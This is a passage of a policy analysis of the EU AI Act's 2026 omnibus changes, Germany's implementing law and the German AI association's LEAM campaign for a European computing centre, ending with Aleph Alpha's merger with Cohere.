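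| Subject | Association's position, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, later if standards are late | The same two dates, with no automatic extension in the recitals |
| Simpler quality management | Extend from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones | Extends it |
| Staff training in AI | Keep a lighter duty | Keeps a lighter duty |
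| Registering systems that a company has judged not to be high-risk | Abolish | Keeps registration but asks for less information |
| Using sensitive personal data to detect bias | Allow where "necessary" | Allows only where "strictly necessary" |
| Machinery with AI | Keep directly under the AI Act | Moves most requirements to machinery law |
| 10^25 FLOP presumption | Delete | Leaves it in place |

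The association got the dates it wanted, which were already in the Commission's proposal as the latest possible start. It lost on machinery, where its interests differed from those of larger industry. A supplier that sells similar software to several industries benefits from one set of AI rules, while a machine builder would rather deal with one set of machinery rules. In *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), Bitkom praised the agreement for sparing industrial companies duplicate tests and paperwork, though it had wanted further changes.

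The relief that Abbou welcomed does not change the rules for GPAI models, which he had fought over in 2023. The regulation postpones the high-risk duties and gives providers of generative AI systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to start marking their output as AI-generated. But its recitals mention no delay to the GPAI rules. Model developers have had to follow those rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, but developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

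This order suits the hypothetical Munich start-up. The Californian developer already has to supply documentation for a newly released model, while the start-up's own duties for its hiring tool begin only in December 2027. If the start-up puts the tool on the market before then, it can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Software companies change their products often, so the exemption may not last long. The delay hurts job applicants, because for another 16 months the Act will not require anyone to show that such tools treat them fairly. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that consumer advocates feared this kind of loss of protection.

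The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The ban covers general image generators too, if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Andrulis had argued in 2023 that developers cannot guard against uses they do not know about. The ban requires providers to anticipate at least this kind of misuse, which "nudification" apps had already made common.

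### Germany's implementing law

The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state, but each country has to decide which authorities will enforce it. The German cabinet adopted its bill on 11 February 2026, according to Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026). The bill makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, the main supervisor. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in finance, and the 16 federal states supervise the systems that their own public bodies use.

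In 2024, Abbou had worried about differences between member states. The association (KI Bundesverband) now found the same problem inside Germany. Its note to members, *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), gave the example of a company that builds AI for schools and might have to negotiate with 16 state authorities about one product. The association welcomed a rule that lets a company go ahead with testing a high-risk system under real conditions if the authority does not answer within 30 days.

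Kilian supported the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur in his statement to the Bundestag in March, but pointed out that its guidelines would not bind the states. He proposed that one authority, usually the Bundesnetzagentur, work out a common interpretation of the Act, and that any state authority departing from it be required to publish its reasons. The states would keep their powers, and a small company could at least find out in advance where it would face different demands.

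He also questioned whether the 43 posts planned for the Bundesnetzagentur were enough. Spain's AI supervisor had about 55 employees, a slightly narrower remit and a much smaller AI industry to oversee. An industry association has good reason to want a well-staffed regulator, since a company waiting for an answer may be unable to sell its product. Kilian also warned that the bill could bankrupt a firm with only one product, because a company that appealed against a BaFin decision would have to comply with it in the meantime.

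The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, has since cleared the way for the law, according to *KI-MIG*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the association of technical inspection companies. The standards are still unfinished, and Kilian now has a formal role in advising on them. When the Commission appointed him to its AI Act Advisory Forum in June 2026, he said in a KI Bundesverband release (2026) that standards had enormous potential to reduce the burden if companies could apply them quickly and cheaply.

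## The campaign for large European AI models

Abbou's warning that regulation would endanger European foundation models assumes that Europe would otherwise build competitive ones. The association had doubted this since 2021, when it started LEAM (Large European AI Models), a campaign for models developed in Europe and for a computing centre to train them.

### What LEAM asked for

Jörg Bienert presented the initiative in Brussels on 30 June 2021. According to a KI Bundesverband statement (2021), he said that American and Chinese organisations dominated the field, and he feared that their models would soon replace other AI products. A concept paper published in June 2022 proposed a high-performance computing centre for AI that would cost about €300 million to build and €20 million a year to run. That month eco, the German internet industry's association and a partner in the project, argued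 in *Why We Need a High-Performance AI Data Centre in Europe* (2022) that without such a centre, European companies might have to choose between giving valuable data to foreign AI suppliers and missing some of the benefits of large models.

The federal economics ministry then paid for a feasibility study, *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* ("Large AI models for Germany"), published in January 2023. KI Bundesverband managed the work and wrote the study with eight partners, including eco, two research institutes and Merantix Momentum, a company from the group that board member Rasmus Rothe co-founded. Several partners could expect work from the centre if the government built it, so the study is best read as a detailed proposal by its supporters.

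The planned computer was a copy of Selene, a machine belonging to the US chip company Nvidia. It would have had 4,480 GPUs, the processors that do most of the work in training. The association estimated the cost over four years as follows (figures rounded):

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Computer, with storage and network | €260 million |
| Electricity | €77.3 million |
| Staff (60 full-time posts) | €36 million |
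| Rented data-centre space | €5.4 million |
| Offices | €0.9 million |
| Total | €379.5 million |

The electricity figure is probably too high. The association assumed that the machine would run at 65 percent of its maximum load, but the calculation gives this figure only at full load. Correcting the error would lower the estimate by about €27 million.

The centre would have needed outside funding for about three quarters of its annual costs of €94.9 million. To comply with EU rules on state aid, the association planned to reserve 80 percent of the computing time for open-source research and development and sell the other 20 percent. An hour on one GPU would cost €2.25 if the machine were always in use. Selling a fifth of the hours at that price would bring in about €17.7 million a year (the study gives €14.5 million, apparently by mistake), and consulting and adapting models would bring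 in another €5.1 million.

A publicly funded institute would develop models and release them as open source. A separate service company, owned by investors alone or jointly with the state, would adapt them for paying customers and could offer higher salaries than the public sector. Start-ups would receive vouchers for computing time. The association also considered having a cloud company buy the machine while LEAM guaranteed to use 60 percent of its capacity for four years. That would have cost €59.4 million a year and avoided most of the initial investment.

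According to the study, Selene needed one to one and a half weeks to train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs about 32 times as much computation, which at Selene's speed would have occupied the whole centre for an estimated seven to eleven months. LEAM would have made it possible to train such a model in Europe, but hardly more than one a year, with no time left for other users.

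Abbou had little visible part in this. Bienert wrote the study's foreword, while Abbou appears only in a list of ten staff members the association thanked. The association's press release of 24 January 2023 does not mention him either, and lists Vanessa Cann, then a managing director, as the press contact (KI Bundesverband, 2023). Abbou used the study's figures under his own name in April 2024.

### Abbou's case for sovereignty

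In *Wird der AI Act zum Innovationsmotor oder zur Innovationsbremse?*, Abbou cited a 2021 finding that only about 6 percent of German companies used AI. He said data protection concerns about non-European models were one of the main reasons. He also cited the LEAM figures, which showed that 73 percent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 percent from China, and concluded that Europe was heading for a "dangerous and irreversible" dependence on foreign suppliers. He also wanted Europeans to ensure that AI was used in line with their democratic values.

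The percentages were shares of all the foundation models the association had counted since 2017, whether or not anyone still used them, though Abbou described them as shares of the models "on the market". The association had picked out the foundation models in a research dataset and added recent ones, for a total of 125. About 91 were American and 19 Chinese. The other 15 or so came from Europe and from countries such as Israel and Russia. The only German model in the study's charts was Aleph Alpha's Luminous.

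This count gives GPT-3 the same weight as a smaller copy of it. That probably understates the American lead, since KI Bundesverband also reported that every breakthrough model and most of the major improvements came from the United States and China. But the count can exaggerate dependence. A company that downloads an American model and runs it on a server in Frankfurt keeps its data, and the developer cannot switch the model off. The company would have neither protection if it used the model over the internet.

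The figures do not measure use. In March 2023 the federal government told the Bundestag that non-European suppliers dominated the market, but that it did not know how much German companies used American models or why (Bundesregierung's *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*).

The association's survey gives limited support to the idea that companies avoided foundation models because they were foreign. The association wrote to 398 companies, nearly all of them members, and 71 replied. Among those that did not use foundation models, about 58 percent each named costs, a lack of open-source models and a lack of data. A third named data protection, and a quarter named the lack of European models. These percentages fit a group of 24 companies, so probably only six named the lack of European models. The large companies that the association interviewed were closer to Abbou's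 view. They wanted to adapt existing models but could not send sensitive data abroad. An open model running in Germany would solve that problem wherever its developer was based, although it might still handle German poorly.

"Irreversible" is the hardest part of Abbou's conclusion to defend. In the study, the association considered a monopoly rather unlikely for the time being because several other developers had already produced models comparable to GPT-3, though it also warned in its outlook of a growing danger of monopoly-like structures. The more ambitious European models had appeared 15 to 24 months after GPT-3, which is a serious delay for a business but one that money and computers can shorten. The government also rejected the association's claim that a lack of computing capacity acutely threatened Germany's digital sovereignty.

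LEAM's computer would still have depended on American chips, and most of the alternatives the association listed, such as those from AMD and Intel, were American too.

### Regulation, capital or computing power

Abbou linked this dependence to the AI Act. He wrote that overregulation could massively impede the development and use of AI in Germany, and he repeated his March call for investment. If regulation had been an important cause of Europe's lag, the LEAM study would be a good place to find evidence of it, because the association had interviewed or surveyed dozens of companies and researchers.

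The researchers who answered the association's survey thought that talented people were leaving Germany because of strict regulation of new technologies, public fears and a lack of investment. Others found the rules unclear. But the AI Act cannot explain the count of 125 models, because developers had published all of them before the Parliament adopted Article 28b in June 2023. Fear of future rules may have discouraged some investors, but the association did not show this.

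The study also contains evidence that regulation could help sell European models. Feiyu Xu, then head of AI at the software company SAP, told the association that in areas such as recruitment SAP could use only models that complied with rules like the AI Act. Bienert promised in the foreword that LEAM would take account of coming European standards and regulation. The legal obstacles that the study describes at length are the EU's limits on state aid, public procurement rules and public-sector pay scales, rather than the AI Act. All three would have made a publicly funded centre slower and less useful to companies.

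The association mainly blamed a lack of computing power, which it called the bottleneck. German universities had good supercomputers, but researchers had to apply for time on them and often waited a long time to get it. With careful planning they could train a model similar to GPT-3, but they could not run the many experiments that lead to a better design. American laboratories ran such experiments almost continuously. The argument is convincing, though the association had set out to plan a computing centre and concentrated on infrastructure. It also named shortages of experts and suitable data, but did not try to measure which shortage mattered most.

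Capital is hard to separate from computing power, because the computer accounted for more than two thirds of LEAM's budget. American developers could buy such machines with private money. In Germany, the association thought private investors were unlikely to finance the whole centre, since the sum was well above what most German and European venture capital funds invested. The High-Tech Gründerfonds, a German start-up fund, provided only single-digit millions. In *Ein KI-Ökosystem für Deutschlands Wettbewerbsfähigkeit*, the association and eco later complained of tax obstacles to venture capital. On the study's evidence, money and access to computers explain the lag much better than regulation does, so Abbou's call for investment is better supported than his warning about the Act.

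### What the governments built instead

In its March 2023 answer, the German government called the concept paper's figure of €300 million plausible but made no commitment. It was still examining the legal and technical options and was also considering existing computing centres. In August, the association praised the research ministry's plans to expand AI infrastructure at a time of tight budgets and again pointed to its own study (KI Bundesverband, 2023). The dedicated LEAM centre does not appear to have been built. In September 2025, seven German researchers were still proposing a strategy for a national AI infrastructure in *Cybernation Deutschland* (Binnig, Peters et al., 2025).

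Public money went to several smaller projects instead. The research ministry set aside €55 million up to 2025 for four AI service centres, which offer computing time and advice to universities and companies. The EU, the federal government and three German states are jointly funding an €85 million project in Stuttgart, which includes a new AI supercomputer. The project is one of the EU's AI Factories, which open public supercomputers to start-ups and established companies as well as researchers, according to an EU description on the Austrian parliament's website. These projects meet part of LEAM's demand, especially for small companies that want to adapt a model.

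In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, more than twenty times the number LEAM had asked for. The scale of the plan supports the association's 2023 diagnosis, but it also shows how quickly the computer LEAM proposed would have fallen behind.

Public funding has also produced a model. The association and Aleph Alpha were both partners in OpenGPT-X, which the economics ministry funded from 2022 to 2024. The project was one of eleven that shared €117 million (KI Bundesverband's *German AI Association and Joint European Disruptive Initiative partner*). In November 2024 the partners released Teuken-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters that they had trained on all 24 official EU languages. This met a need identified in the LEAM study, which had found that existing models covered most European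 languages very poorly. Teuken-7B was smaller than the twelve-billion-parameter model the partners had been training in early 2023, and much smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Companies could run and adapt Teuken-7B themselves, but it did not put Europe level with the leading American developers.

A newer project, SOOFI, plans an open model of about 100 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the project has released one. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would reach the AI Act's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, if it used all its parameters for every token. Even an open model of the kind LEAM's supporters want could therefore fall under the strict rules that the association wants to loosen, and a publicly funded consortium would then have to budget for the tests.

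### What became of Aleph Alpha

LEAM's supporters could point to Aleph Alpha as proof that Germany could build a large language model. The company had objected to the draft AI Act in 2023, but it gave up competing at the frontier for commercial reasons. Andrulis told Bloomberg in September 2024 that having a European language model was not enough as a business model and did not justify the investment. The company turned to software that helps businesses and authorities use AI, including other developers' models.

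On 16 September 2026, Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for companies and governments. Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal still needed regulatory approval then (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*).

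*Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial portal 中财网, gives the fullest account of the terms of Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha's base in Heidelberg will concentrate on research. The Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, will invest €500 million and supply computing power through its cloud business. The group is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips, so a private company is now providing what LEAM had asked the state to finance.

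The two companies said they were merging because of growing demand for AI systems that customers can run on their own infrastructure and that meet local regulatory requirements. Cohere (2026) also promised investment in both home countries and special safeguards for digital sovereignty. On this view, sovereignty depends on where a system runs and who controls it, so a company based partly in Toronto can offer it. This standard is weaker than that of LEAM, which wanted Europeans to develop the models themselves. The companies also presented local regulation as a reason for customers to buy, much as Xu had suggested in 2023.

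Aleph Alpha's revenue supports Abbou's concern about costs. The company took in less than €1 million in 2023, according to 中财网, and The Future Society estimated that complying with Article 28b would cost €0.8 million, which would have been most of a year's revenue. But even without the Act, the company would not have had enough customers to pay for a competitive model.

The French developer Mistral fared better under the same law. In September 2026, more than a year after the duties for model developers took effect, it raised €3 billion at a valuation of over €21 billion.
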